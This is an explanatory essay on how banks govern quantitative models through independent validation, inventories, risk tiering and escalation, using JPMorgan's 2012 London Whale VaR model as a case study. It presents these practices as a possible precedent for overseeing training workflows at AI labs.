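# Independent model validation in banks as a precedent for AI labs

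## What model risk management is and why banks adopted it

Model risk management is the work a bank does to keep its quantitative models from causing bad decisions. Banks rely on these models to choose borrowers, value contracts that rarely trade and estimate how much they could lose. From April 2011 to April 2026, the main US guidance on the subject was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve. It called on banks to have models checked by people who had not built them, and to control how staff developed, changed and used models.

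The people who build a model usually know it better than anyone else in the firm, their pay or standing may depend on its results, and they can often change it without anyone above them noticing. A senior manager who sees a figure change in a report has little way to tell whether the market moved or somebody altered an assumption. Researchers at AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in a similar position. They write the training code and choose the data, their employers reward them for a model that performs well, and many of their changes are too small or too technical for colleagues outside the team to follow. Banks have had written guidance on this problem since 2000.

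### What banks build models for

Credit scoring is the simplest case. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes how modelers build a scorecard. It is a chapter of the credit card examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, and its text dates from March 2007. Modelers draw a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 whose accounts turned out good, 1,000 whose accounts turned out bad and about 750 whom the bank rejected. They look for the characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad and assign points to each possible value of those characteristics. A new applicant's points add up to a score, and the bank lends if the score is at or above a cut-off.

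In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into estimates. They divided it into three parts: input, processing and reporting. A hypothetical credit card scorecard shows how these fit together. The input part supplies the application form and credit report, along with an assumption that new borrowers will behave like those in the sample used to build the scorecard. The processing part assigns points and adds them up: 25 for four years with the same employer, 15 for renting a home and 60 for a clean payment record. An applicant who meets all three criteria scores 100, which is above the cut-off of 95, and gets the card. The reporting part shows the loan officer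 the score, the cut-off and perhaps the share of past borrowers at that score who defaulted.

Even this model relies on many judgments. People have to decide what counts as a bad account (90 days late is a common threshold for ordinary borrowers) and estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved if the bank had accepted them. According to the FDIC, setting the points may be the hardest step. The points are also stored numbers that can be changed. If the points for renters go from 15 to 20, a renter who scored 92 yesterday passes today, even though the form and the cut-off look the same.

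Derivative pricing leaves more room for opinion. A derivative is a contract whose payoff depends on the price of something else, such as a share or a currency. If a derivative trades often, the bank can look up its price. But many are made to order for one client and hardly trade, so the bank records a value calculated with its own model. Derman (2001), in *The Principles & Practice of Verifying Derivative Prices*, drew on practice at Goldman Sachs and compared such a model to a recipe for mixing simpler securities that together should behave like the contract, and for adjusting the mixture as prices move. Although the contract fixes the payoff exactly, how the underlying securities will behave is a matter of opinion, and Derman held that no model of that behavior is the correct one. The bank may hold the contract for years, and throughout that time its modeled value affects daily profit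 and loss, and with it the careers and pay of the traders and salespeople who deal in it. Derman wanted someone other than the developer to test and certify every new model, and wanted every change logged.

Value-at-risk, or VaR, summarizes the risk of a trading portfolio as one figure, the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. If a bank's VaR at the 1% level is $50 million, it should lose more than that on two or three trading days a year. The FDIC noted in *Model Governance* (2005) that some large banks already used VaR models to determine the capital that regulators required them to hold against trading losses. A lower estimate left a bank with more money to use elsewhere, which is a strong reason to have someone disinterested check the estimate. Errors in other models can also affect VaR. The OCC pointed out in *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook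 for its examiners, that a VaR model takes the portfolio's current value as an input, and that this value can come from pricing models.

### Error and misuse

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) used the term "model risk" for the harm a bank could suffer by relying on a model's results, and gave two main causes.

One was error, which could come from a wrong theory, an unrepresentative sample, faulty code or bad data. For example, if the scorecard program treats a blank employment field as long service, it gives applicants points they haven't earned.

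The other was misuse, which can occur even when the model contains no mistake. A scorecard fitted to customers with good credit histories may rank those customers well but fail badly when the bank uses it in a new line of business for people with poor ones. The FDIC's manual warned against this. A bank could also begin misusing a model without making any decision, because its customers or the market had changed while the model stayed the same. The distinction predated 2011. *Model Risk and Its Control* (2000) cites Derman's 1996 list of model risks, which has separate entries for an incorrect model and the inappropriate use of a correct one.

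Checking a model's mathematics is not enough, because models can also be misused. When the guidance came out, Mark Levonian, then the OCC's senior deputy comptroller for economics, compared model failures to car accidents, most of which are the driver's fault. In the OCC's release that day (OCC, 2011), he attributed many of the model problems of recent years to improper use or weak internal governance. The release includes no count of cases, so this is a supervisor's impression, though he was in a position to see many banks.

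The agencies held that model risk grew with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of its possible impact. They also wanted banks to consider their models together. For example, if a mortgage scorecard, a loss forecast and a pricing model all use the same house-price projection, each may pass inspection alone, but an error in the projection will affect all three at once.

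### From the 2000 bulletin to the 2021 handbook

The guidance that led to SR 11-7 began with the OCC's bulletin *Model Validation*, issued on 30 May 2000. The OCC had seen several cases in which decision makers relied on wrong prices or exposure estimates, or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their bank's profits and reputation. In many more cases, the bank had avoided a large loss only by luck. The OCC named no banks and gave no figures, so the scale of the problem is hard to judge.

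The OCC warned in its bulletin that a modest change to the assumed future volatility of interest rates could shrink a bank's reported exposure or raise the recorded value of a derivative. Senior managers would generally not notice the change, which could hide a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit. The OCC considered it best practice to document every change and submit it for independent review, and it wanted only approved people to be able to alter the code. Internal auditors were to confirm that no model went into use without the validators' formal approval. Five years later, the FDIC still described the bulletin as the primary source of formal regulatory guidance on model governance.

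In 2007, as the financial crisis began, rating agencies downgraded large numbers of collateralized debt obligations, securities that pass on the payments from pools of loans or bonds. In *Q&A*, an interview with Derman, Carver wrote that the financial models of the period had proved inadequate. The crisis very probably lent weight to SR 11-7, but the letter does not mention the crisis, and the worry about hidden changes was already a decade old when the letter came out. The Federal Reserve cited only "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years". The joint guidance pointed to slower developments, namely that banks were applying models to more complex products and to more ambitious tasks, such as measuring risk across the whole firm, and that new capital rules had encouraged some of this.

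On 4 April 2011, the Federal Reserve issued the guidance as SR 11-7, and the OCC (2011) issued the same text as Bulletin 2011-12, replacing its bulletin from 2000. Earlier texts had concentrated on validation. The main change was that the new one also covered how banks developed and used models and who was in charge of them. In 2012, with the guidance in place, JPMorgan Chase still lost billions of dollars on trades, which Heires (2012), in *Finance Isn't Science*, attributed partly to over-reliance on a VaR model.

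The FDIC adopted the guidance in June 2017, citing consistency among the banking agencies. Its letter, *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), generally exempted institutions with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. Little changed for the FDIC's larger banks because, as Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz observed in *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (2017), the agency had been applying the guidance to them for some time. In August 2021 the OCC published a handbook with detailed procedures for examiners inspecting a bank's practice. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and in *Model Risk Management* (2026) the OCC withdrew both its 2011 bulletin and the handbook.

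### The three elements of the 2011 guidance

The first element was model development, implementation and use. Developers were to start with a clear statement of the model's purpose, explain the theory and its weak points, show that the data suited the task, and test extreme inputs to find where the model stopped working. Use was a further test, because managers affected by a model's results have reasons to question them. But the Federal Reserve and OCC cautioned that users concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay, and are less likely to challenge a result that favors them. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on the number of new cards will complain about a scorecard that rejects too many applicants, but has little reason to report one that accepts too many.

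Validation, the second element, meant checking that a model performed as intended and finding its limits. The validators were generally staff who had not built the model, did not use it, and had no stake in the result. They were to examine the model's inputs and reports as well as its calculations, and to hold vendor models to the same standards as in-house ones. Validation continued after a model went into use, and banks were to review each model at least once a year.

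The third element was governance, which meant policies that the board or its delegates approved and reviewed annually, a firm-wide inventory of models, documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand it, and the authority to restrict a model's use. The agencies warned that weak governance would undermine model risk management even where development and validation were satisfactory. They allowed a community bank with a few models of moderate complexity to do much less than a large trading bank.

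### Owners, control staff and auditors

The guidance divided the daily work among three groups, which many banks call lines of defense. The model owner was normally the business unit that used the model, which in the example above was the credit card division. It was responsible for the model's use and performance, and had to make sure the model had been validated, report new or changed models promptly, and give the validators whatever they needed. This gave owners a good deal of indirect influence over validation, because the validators might not learn of a change if the owner failed to report it.

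Risk-control staff, who worked outside the business unit, set and monitored limits on model use, managed independent validation, and took problems to senior management with a plan to fix them. They were responsible for ensuring that models faced "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who could get a model changed. They could restrict a model's use or allow it before validation was complete, but only temporarily and under other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation.

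Internal audit checked whether the other two groups were doing their jobs. Auditors looked at whether validations happened on time, whether the inventory was complete and accurate, and whether the validators had the skill, standing and incentives to report bad news. They were not supposed to repeat the validations, and an auditor who had helped to validate models could not assess the framework as a whole. The inventory check was perhaps the most useful for catching an unreported model, since it did not rely on the owner to disclose it.

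### What a training workflow is

An AI lab has to control more than a scorecard. It has to control a training workflow, which is the code, data, settings, reward signals and decisions through which it produces a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a model as a network of simple processing units, with weights that are numbers setting the strength of the connections between them. In a training run, software feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and gives the model a broad base of information. Fine-tuning then trains it further, for instance on a smaller set of examples from one field. In reinforcement learning, one form of this later training, the model produces outputs and receives a reward signal, a score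 that may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is right. The software then adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers don't set the weights by hand, the way a modeler sets the points on a scorecard, but they do choose the reward, and a small change to it can alter how the finished model behaves.

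## Deciding what counts as a model and how closely to review it

Owners, control staff and auditors could review only what the bank had recognized as a model. So before validation, someone had to decide whether a method was a model and, if it was, add it to the model inventory and assign it a risk tier, which set how closely validators would examine it. Mistakes were hard to catch later because a method missing from the inventory had no validator and no deadline.

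### The 2011 and 2026 definitions

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model broadly. Its theories, techniques and assumptions could be "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical", and its inputs could be matters of opinion, as long as its output was a number. For example, a bank was using a model if a committee rated countries from 1 to 10 on political stability and a formula converted the ratings into expected losses.

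Many banks adopted this wording. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2020) found in *Model Risk Management* that 58% of respondents used the definition as written or with some modifications. They still had trouble applying it, and the definition of a model and the method for assigning tiers were among the topics on which they most often wanted more guidance.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC, joined by the FDIC, narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies did not define "complex". They dropped mathematical theories from the list, along with the words "techniques, and assumptions", so a method that applies an assumption but no theory no longer clearly qualifies. They also excluded simple arithmetic of the kind done in spreadsheets, and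 deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as a rule that rejects every applicant under 18. A scorecard also gives the same applicant the same result every time, but it has a theory behind it because its points come from a statistical analysis of past borrowers. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance.

In its 2021 handbook, the OCC used "tool" for a quantitative method that didn't qualify as a model, and accepted that banks might control tools much less strictly than models. But it considered it sound practice to keep an inventory of all quantitative tools, whatever their label. Under the 2026 guidance, each bank decides how to govern anything outside the guidance's definition of a model.

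The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, chose a wider definition. In its *Model risk management principles for banks*, a model turns input data into "output", rather than the "quantitative estimates" of the American texts. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *New BoE rules could force banks to cull multiplying models* that the rules would cover activities banks had never thought of as modeling, and that banks might have to use fewer models as a result.

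### What the inventory recorded

The 2011 guidance called for a named party to maintain one firm-wide inventory of models, even if each business line kept its own list. The inventory was to include models in use, under development, or recently retired. The table shows the information the agencies suggested recording, with hypothetical entries for a credit card scorecard.

| Information | Example entry |
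|---|---|
| Purpose and products | Approve or reject applications for the standard card |
| Actual or expected use | About 20,000 applications a month |
| Restrictions on use | Not for applicants with a past default |
| Type and source of inputs | Application form, credit report |
| Underlying components, including other models | Income-estimation model |
| Outputs and their intended use | Score, which loan officers compare with the cut-off |
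| Whether the model works properly | Yes |
| Last update | January 2015 |
| Exceptions to policy | January update in use before validation is complete, until 30 June 2015 |
| Responsible people | Names of the lead developer and lead validator |
| Validation dates | Last completed May 2013, next due June 2015 |
| Period for which the model should remain valid | Until 2017 |

The restriction on use is listed so that a manager in another division knows not to use the scorecard for riskier customers. The income-estimation model is listed because it is an upstream model: its output is an input to the scorecard, so an error in it will affect the scorecard too. The exception is listed so that an auditor knows the bank is relying on something nobody has finished checking.

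The OCC's handbook suggested further fields, such as the model's version number, whether an outside vendor had built it, and any manual adjustments to its output. Some banks recorded many more. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025), which covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, found that large banks stored an average of 63 data fields per model and small ones 30. About a quarter of the banks surveyed managed their model risk work in Excel. The 2026 guidance lists no fields and calls only for enough information to understand the risks of models individually and together.

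### Assigning a tier

The 2011 guidance expected more rigor where models had a material effect on business decisions, but left banks to work out the details. Materiality is more prominent in the 2026 text, a shift that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts among its substantive changes. The agencies now separate the ingredients of model risk:

- *Inherent risk* comes from the model itself, including its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data.
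- *Exposure* is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio.
- *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for. Meeting a regulatory requirement or managing financial risk generally makes a model riskier.

Exposure and purpose together determine *materiality*. A complicated model may therefore be immaterial, and a simple one highly material.

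*Model risk tiering*, by Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, reports that banks mainly use either scorecards, which add up points, or decision trees, which sort models through a series of questions. The agencies prescribe no formula, so the following scorecard is hypothetical. A bank gives a model 1 to 3 points each for inherent risk, exposure and purpose. For exposure, a model gets 1 point if it affects less than $1 billion of business, 2 points for $1 billion to $10 billion, and 3 points above that. A total of 7 or more puts the model in Tier 1, the highest-risk class, 5 or 6 puts it in Tier 2, and anything lower puts it in Tier 3.

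| Method | Inherent risk | Exposure | Purpose | Materiality (exposure + purpose) | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage default model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Marketing model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Spreadsheet feeding the capital report | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The mortgage model estimates how likely each borrower in a $40 billion loan portfolio is to default, and the bank uses the estimates to decide how much to set aside for losses. Validators examine the model's design, data and code before anyone uses it. They also compare its forecasts with actual defaults, review it every year and repeat the full validation every two years.

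The marketing model uses machine learning to predict which customers will answer a mailed offer. It is as complicated as the mortgage model, but its errors would mostly cost the bank wasted postage. Its complexity alone puts it in Tier 2, which requires a full validation every three years. A decision tree that began with materiality would put it straight in the bottom tier. The 2026 guidance permits something close to this. A bank may treat a model as immaterial because of its exposure and purpose, and then only keep track of it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A decision to use the marketing model to set credit limits would be one such condition.

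The spreadsheet multiplies $20 billion of unused credit lines by 40%, the share that staff expect customers to draw in a downturn, and adds the resulting $8 billion to the exposures in the capital report. If someone changes 40% to 30%, the reported exposures fall by $2 billion. Under the 2011 definition the spreadsheet was a model, because it applied an assumption to produce an estimate. Validators could check the formulas quickly and spend most of their time on the evidence for the 40%. Under the 2026 definition the bank can reasonably call it simple arithmetic, and then nobody scores it. This seems to be the weakest point of the new definition, because the tiers already allowed banks to spend little time on unimportant methods, and the exclusion for simple arithmetic also covers important ones.

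### How many models and how many validators

The number of models varies enormously between banks. The Risk Management Association (RMA, 2024) surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks, and found a mean of 175 models per bank. *Model Risk*, Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, found some with only 25 to 74 models and one US bank of global importance with between 2,500 and 4,999. The large banks in Deloitte's sample, those with more than €100 billion in assets, averaged 365 models, excluding six banks with between 1,205 and 3,774 each.

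It is less clear whether the number of models is still rising at all banks. Every bank in a 2026 survey published in Moody's *The Evolving Model Risk Management Landscape in Banking* had more models than two years earlier, but Moody's has an interest in this result because it sells models and risk software to banks. Deloitte found a large increase since 2023 at large banks, but slight decreases at small and medium-sized ones. It also warned against comparing banks' counts closely, because one bank may count a credit rating system as one model while another counts every default model separately.

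Staffing figures are scarcer. In RMA's 2024 survey, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 model validators and wanted 18 more. *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), which covered 53 firms, found a median of two developers for every validator. JPMorgan Chase (2014) told shareholders that it had more than 250 employees in Model Risk and Development, an increase of more than 130, and that they had completed over 450 model reviews in 2013. That is fewer than two reviews per employee, although the team also built capital models.

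The models of RMA's respondents were split almost evenly among high, moderate and low risk, with typical intervals between full validations of two, three and five years respectively. A bank with 1,000 models on that schedule would need about 344 validations a year. With 115 validators, each would have to complete about three, in addition to annual reviews and other work. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* (Risk.net, 2026) reported banks' complaints that they were using scarce resources to validate models of limited importance. Those complaints support the case for tiers, but the pressure on resources also gives staff a reason to keep methods off the list of models.

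### How methods escape review

A bank can avoid validating a model by classifying it as a tool. Before the new guidance came out, ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, surveyed banks on how they treated AI systems under different labels. Of the institutions that classified AI systems as models, 87% validated them at least sometimes. For AI systems classified as non-model tools, 60% of institutions did no validation and the other 40% did it only sometimes. Many banks also put AI systems in a separate inventory, and 42% of respondents never validated the systems listed there.

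These figures do not prove that banks choose labels to avoid work, since some of the tools are presumably simple or unimportant, and banks may have been unsure how to classify a new technology. In RMA's surveys, the share of banks with AI or machine-learning tools that listed them as models fell from 90% in 2022 to 66% in 2024. RMA attributed the drop partly to what banks were learning about generative AI. Still, the model owner should not choose a label with such large consequences. Control staff could choose it and record their reasons, so that an auditor can check whether similar methods got similar labels.

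Other methods never get a label because nobody reports them. Anyone can build a spreadsheet without thinking of it as a model. ProSight found that 62% of institutions ran a company-wide survey every year to find new models and check their inventories, but this works only if people answer fully. About three-quarters of the banks in Deloitte's survey had at least 75% of their models in the inventory, though this can only be an estimate because a bank can't count models it hasn't found. A bank could find models more reliably by starting from an important figure, such as the capital ratio, and tracing it back through every file that contributed to it.

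Splitting a model can also reduce the review it gets. Suppose the bank in the example replaces its mortgage model with 50 state models, each covering $800 million of loans. Exposure falls from 3 points to 1. If each state model is also a little simpler, inherent risk falls from 3 to 2, and the total drops from 9 to 6. All 50 models are now in Tier 2, although together they still cover the same $40 billion of loans. A split can be justified, since borrowers in Texas and Ohio may behave differently. The 2011 guidance required banks to list as a separate model any variation that needed its own validation and to cross-reference it with the others, but the cross-references help only if someone also scores the group as a whole.

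### Errors that models share

Scoring models one at a time also misses aggregate risk, which arises when models depend on each other or share data, methods or assumptions. The three models in the earlier example, for instance, all used the same house-price forecast. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being badly wrong in a given year. All three would be badly wrong in the same year about once in 8,000 years if their errors were independent, but about once in 20 years if the errors all came from the shared forecast.

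If the inventory's entries on inputs and upstream models are complete, risk staff can use them to find every model that depends on the house-price forecast and give the forecast a tier that reflects all of those uses. The OCC's handbook noted that banks often considered such interrelationships in their ratings. But if the forecast comes from a spreadsheet that the bank has classified as simple arithmetic, it may have no entry of its own, and different validators may review the models that use it without ever discussing it with each other.

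## Who validates a model and what power they have to stop it

Once a bank had inventoried a model and assigned it a tier, it needed a validator who would look for defects, recognize them and be able to get them fixed. Control staff had to ensure this "effective challenge", and a validator whose report was accurate but changed nothing had not provided it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC held that effective challenge depended on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

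### Incentives

Validators who have no part in building or using a model lose little by finding fault with it. The agencies favored separation for this reason but did not think it was enough. They suggested tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they were. They also wanted a corporate culture that encouraged people to question decisions.

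If a bank pays its validators a bonus for each approval they complete by the end of the year, they have a reason to approve models even if they work in a different building from the developers and report to a different executive. The bank could give them a reason to look harder by having a senior colleague repeat a few of each validator's reviews and basing the bonus on how little the validator missed.

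The agencies therefore said that separate reporting lines could support independence, but that banks should judge independence "by actions and outcomes". They let developers and users do some of the validation work, since those people are sometimes best placed to do it. An independent party then had to review that work critically and carry out further checks. For the credit card scorecard, the developer, who has already prepared the data, might compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The validator would look at which accounts the developer had left out, then repeat the comparison for a period the developer had not chosen.

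A bank could judge the outcomes by looking at how complete and clear the documentation was, which problems objective reviewers identified, and what management did about them. This makes sense because an organization chart can't show whether anyone asked hard questions. But outcomes are harder to assess than reporting lines, which an auditor can check on the first day. A validator who reports few problems may be timid or may be reviewing good models, and an outsider often can't tell which until a model fails.

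In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC put even less weight on structure. They say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organizes its risk function. Reviewers still need enough independence to stay objective, and the agencies still name misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest. But they dropped the passages on pay and culture, which were the parts of the 2011 text that explained how banks could create good incentives without a separate department.

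### Competence

Validators needed the technical skill to analyze a model. The agencies also expected them to know the line of business that used it, because some defects can't be found by checking the mathematics. Suppose the accounts in the scorecard's sample all came from a promotion that charged no interest for the first year, and the developer counted defaults only during that year. A statistician might find every calculation correct, but someone who had worked in credit cards would ask whether defaults rose once the bank began charging interest.

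The agencies called a model's developer an important source of information but warned validators not to rely on the developer as an objective or sole source. In practice, validators have to ask the developer how the model works and then check the answers against the code and data. Separating validators from developers therefore adds time, which a bank can reduce by hiring validators who have built similar models.

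A bank could also pay outside experts to validate a model. The agencies thought this might add knowledge and another level of challenge, but that fees would be higher and outsiders would need time to learn the bank's data and systems. They wanted the bank to have a written scope of work, a backup plan in case the outside firm became unavailable, and someone on staff who could understand and evaluate the results. Consultants who hope for another contract may have less incentive to challenge the model than they appear to.

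### Influence

The agencies wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take their findings to higher levels of management. The person or unit they reported to needed enough standing to get problems fixed promptly and properly. Reporting lines, titles and rank could reflect this standing, but the agencies suggested it would show more directly in a pattern of cases where validation had led the bank to change a model or how it used one.

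An auditor can look for that pattern by checking what happened to each of last year's findings. Corrections to the documentation show little, but it is much more informative if a validator delayed a model that a profitable business wanted and was not overruled.

A validator's power to stop a model often depends on whether the chief risk officer supports the decision when someone senior objects to it. For example, a validator might refuse to approve a pricing model, and the head of trading, who is several grades more senior, might call the chief risk officer to complain. If the chief risk officer overrules the validator without a good reason, all the bank's validators learn that their authority to object means little in practice, even though it remains in the bank's policy.

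The 2026 guidance still requires reviewers to have enough standing and influence to bring about change, but it no longer calls for them to have explicit authority to escalate findings.

### The decisions open to a validator

The 2011 guidance's passages on deficiencies, limits and exceptions imply five decisions, though it had no fixed list. The table applies these decisions to a hypothetical new scorecard.

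| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | No defect matters for the intended use | The bank scores all applications for its standard card |
| Approve with conditions | The validator knows of a defect that the owner can fix while the bank uses the model under other controls | The owner must correct an error in the employment field by 30 June |
| Restrict use | The model works in some circumstances but not in others | No use for applicants with a past default |
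| Reject | The defects are too severe to fix within the model's framework | The sample comes from a country with different lending laws, so the developers must start again |
| Grant a temporary exception | The validator has not finished | The bank may use the scorecard until 30 June, for credit lines under $2,000 |

If validation found a significant deficiency, the agencies expected the bank to keep the model out of use, or to allow it only under very tight constraints, until the bank had fixed the problem. The 2026 text says validation should clarify appropriate use and whether corrective action is needed, but it does not mention rejection.

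Under both a conditional approval and a temporary exception, a bank uses a model while work remains outstanding. The validator has finished the review before giving a conditional approval, and can match the condition to a known defect. Nobody knows yet what is wrong with a model used under an exception, so the limits have to protect the bank against defects of any kind. A cap on the size of credit lines does this because it reduces the damage whatever the cause.

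The timing of a condition also matters. If a condition must be met before a model can be used, an owner who wants to use the model has a strong reason to meet it. Once the model is in use, the owner weighs any remaining work against everything else in the budget, and the validator has to keep asking for it.

Validators could also require a compensating control. The Federal Reserve's examples were adjusting the model's output and relying on other models. But an adjustment can create false comfort. The joint guidance warned that an extreme point on a badly estimated distribution may not be conservative. Suppose a portfolio's daily results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $40 million. Its VaR at the 5% level is then 1.645 × $40 million, or about $66 million. If a faulty model puts the standard deviation at $20 million, a cautious manager might switch to the stricter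 1% level and get 2.326 × $20 million, or about $47 million. The manager believes this figure is conservative, but it is $19 million below the correct figure at the 5% level.

The grounds for using a model before validation have widened. In 2011 the agencies discussed cases where a bank could not complete the necessary work first, for example because it had too little data, and control staff could grant temporary exceptions in other cases. In 2026 they gave "an urgent business need" as an example of a sufficient reason. They still advise banks to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and to consider limits or closer monitoring, but they no longer mention a deadline. This change is risky because the business unit that wants the model usually decides what is urgent.

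### From finding to closure

A finding is a recorded defect that someone requires the bank to fix. The 2011 guidance told banks to keep records of each problem and its resolution, but let them decide the detailed steps. The following hypothetical case uses an error mentioned earlier, in which a scorecard program treats a blank employment field as long service.

A validator notices that 600 of last month's 20,000 applicants left the field blank and each received 25 points for it. The validator rescores their applications without those points and finds that 150 passed only because of the error. The written finding describes the defect, includes the 150 cases as evidence, names the credit card division as responsible for the fix, and sets a 60-day deadline. Until then, loan officers must decide every application with a blank field by hand.

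The developer changes the code so that a blank field earns no points, and the owner reports that the work is finished. The validator rescores all 20,000 applications, confirms that the 150 applicants now fail, checks that the scores of the 19,400 who filled in the field have not changed, and then closes the finding. If the owner could close it, a promise to change the code might be enough. If the deadline passes without a fix, control staff can take the matter to senior management or suspend the scorecard. Internal auditors can later check some closed findings for the evidence that justified closing them.

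### JPMorgan's new VaR model

In January 2012, nine months after the guidance came out, a review group at JPMorgan Chase approved a new VaR model with conditions that nobody enforced. The model belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The CIO also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. According to exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the CIO's positions in these derivatives grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by 30 March 2012. Bruno Iksil worked on the portfolio in London, and other traders called him the London Whale because his trades were so large that they moved the market.

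The two main accounts of what happened are a January 2013 report by a task force of JPMorgan managers and a report by the Senate subcommittee's staff, published two months later. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the task force's report an inside job. He pointed out that the task force described its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with the conclusions Dimon had reached about himself. That is a good reason to be skeptical of what the task force wrote about senior executives. Its account of the model review is easier to trust because it is so unflattering to the bank.

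Kwak (2013) recounts in *The Importance of Excel* that the developer was a mathematician in London who had previously worked at a company that built analytical models. But according to the task force's list of six failings, quoted by Calleam, a project-management consultancy, he had never built or implemented a VaR model before and had asked for more support than the CIO provided. He reported to the front office, the side of the business that made the trades, and he operated the model after its approval.

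The front office had good reason to want the new model, since a lower VaR estimate would help the bank stay within its limit without anyone having to sell. In January the old model showed the portfolio's VaR rising as the traders added positions, which pushed JPMorgan over its bank-wide VaR limit. Under the bank's rules, a business unit that exceeded a limit had to start reducing its exposure immediately unless it got a one-off approval. Dimon and other executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million.

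Emails in the Senate exhibits show that CIO staff understood this. In one, the writer estimated that the new method would reduce the CIO's VaR from the reported figure of more than $115 million to about $76 million. The writer expected final approval the following Monday, which would end the limit problems that day. Another email included the advice to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Capital was also in dispute. In mid-January the CIO put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate required capital, at $20.9 billion. The bank's quantitative research group had given an average of $40.3 billion for December. According to a March email, the CIO needed "to win on the methodology".

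### What the review group checked

JPMorgan's Model Review Group examined the model's methodology and the test results that the CIO submitted. Bank policy did not require back-testing, which compares forecasts with later results, and the group asked for only a little of it. According to the task force, the group also did not analyze the submitted results closely enough.

The group also did not compare the new model's figures with those of the existing one. It saw no point in doing so because it reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and would therefore be more accurate. The 2011 guidance recommended running the original and adjusted versions of a model side by side and testing both against actual outcomes. A large gap would have forced the CIO to explain why its VaR had fallen by half, though it would not have proved that the new model was wrong, since the old one might have overstated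 the risk.

The group noticed that CIO staff had to run the model by copying data from one Excel spreadsheet and pasting it into the next, a process the group described as "error prone". It still approved the model on 30 January 2012, with an action plan that required the CIO to automate the calculation at the same time. Kwak notes that the group also asked the CIO to fix another significant flaw. The task force concluded that the group had no basis for thinking the CIO could automate the model that quickly. Neither the group nor the CIO's own risk managers checked whether the CIO had done so, and it never did.

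### The formula error and the fall in VaR

Errors in manual spreadsheets can be hard to see. R-bloggers' *Did an Excel error bring down the London Whale?* points out that an edit can leave a formula covering too few rows or drawing on the wrong data. After the losses became public, the Model Review Group reviewed the CIO's model again and found several errors. The best known was in a formula for the relative change in a rate. The developer had meant to divide the difference between the new and old rates by the average of the two, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

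If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct relative change is the difference, 10, divided by the average, 105, or about 9.5%. The formula divided by the sum, 210, which gives about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the formula halved every change it measured and made the market look half as volatile as it was.

The Senate investigation found that the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million when the bank switched to the new model. On 10 May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and restated the CIO's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

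The formula error may not explain the whole drop in VaR, even though both involve a factor of two. The task force thought the error had probably lowered VaR, but it could not say by how much, because the error may not have affected every instrument and other effects may have partly offset it. It also didn't know when the error had entered the spreadsheet. The CIO changed formulas and code frequently, so the error may not have existed when the Model Review Group approved the model. A more thorough review in January would not necessarily have caught it. Automation and control over later changes, whose absence also caused trouble at the investment firm Two Sigma, would have been more likely to catch it.

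### What the model caused and what the traders caused

JPMorgan lost about $6 billion because its traders built up a huge position, which then fell in value and was too large to sell quickly. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the bank had laid part of the blame on the spreadsheet error, but the VaR model didn't make the trades. Some of the traders could see the danger without a model. In one internal email from January, the writer called the size of the positions "scary".

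The traders also recorded favorable values for their holdings. On 20 March their reported loss for the year was about $275 million, but according to an internal email, $600 million to $800 million was missing from the reported results. They first estimated the loss for 10 April at $5.7 million, then at $394.7 million. The VaR model played no part in this because it estimated what the portfolio might lose in the future, not the losses the traders reported it had already made.

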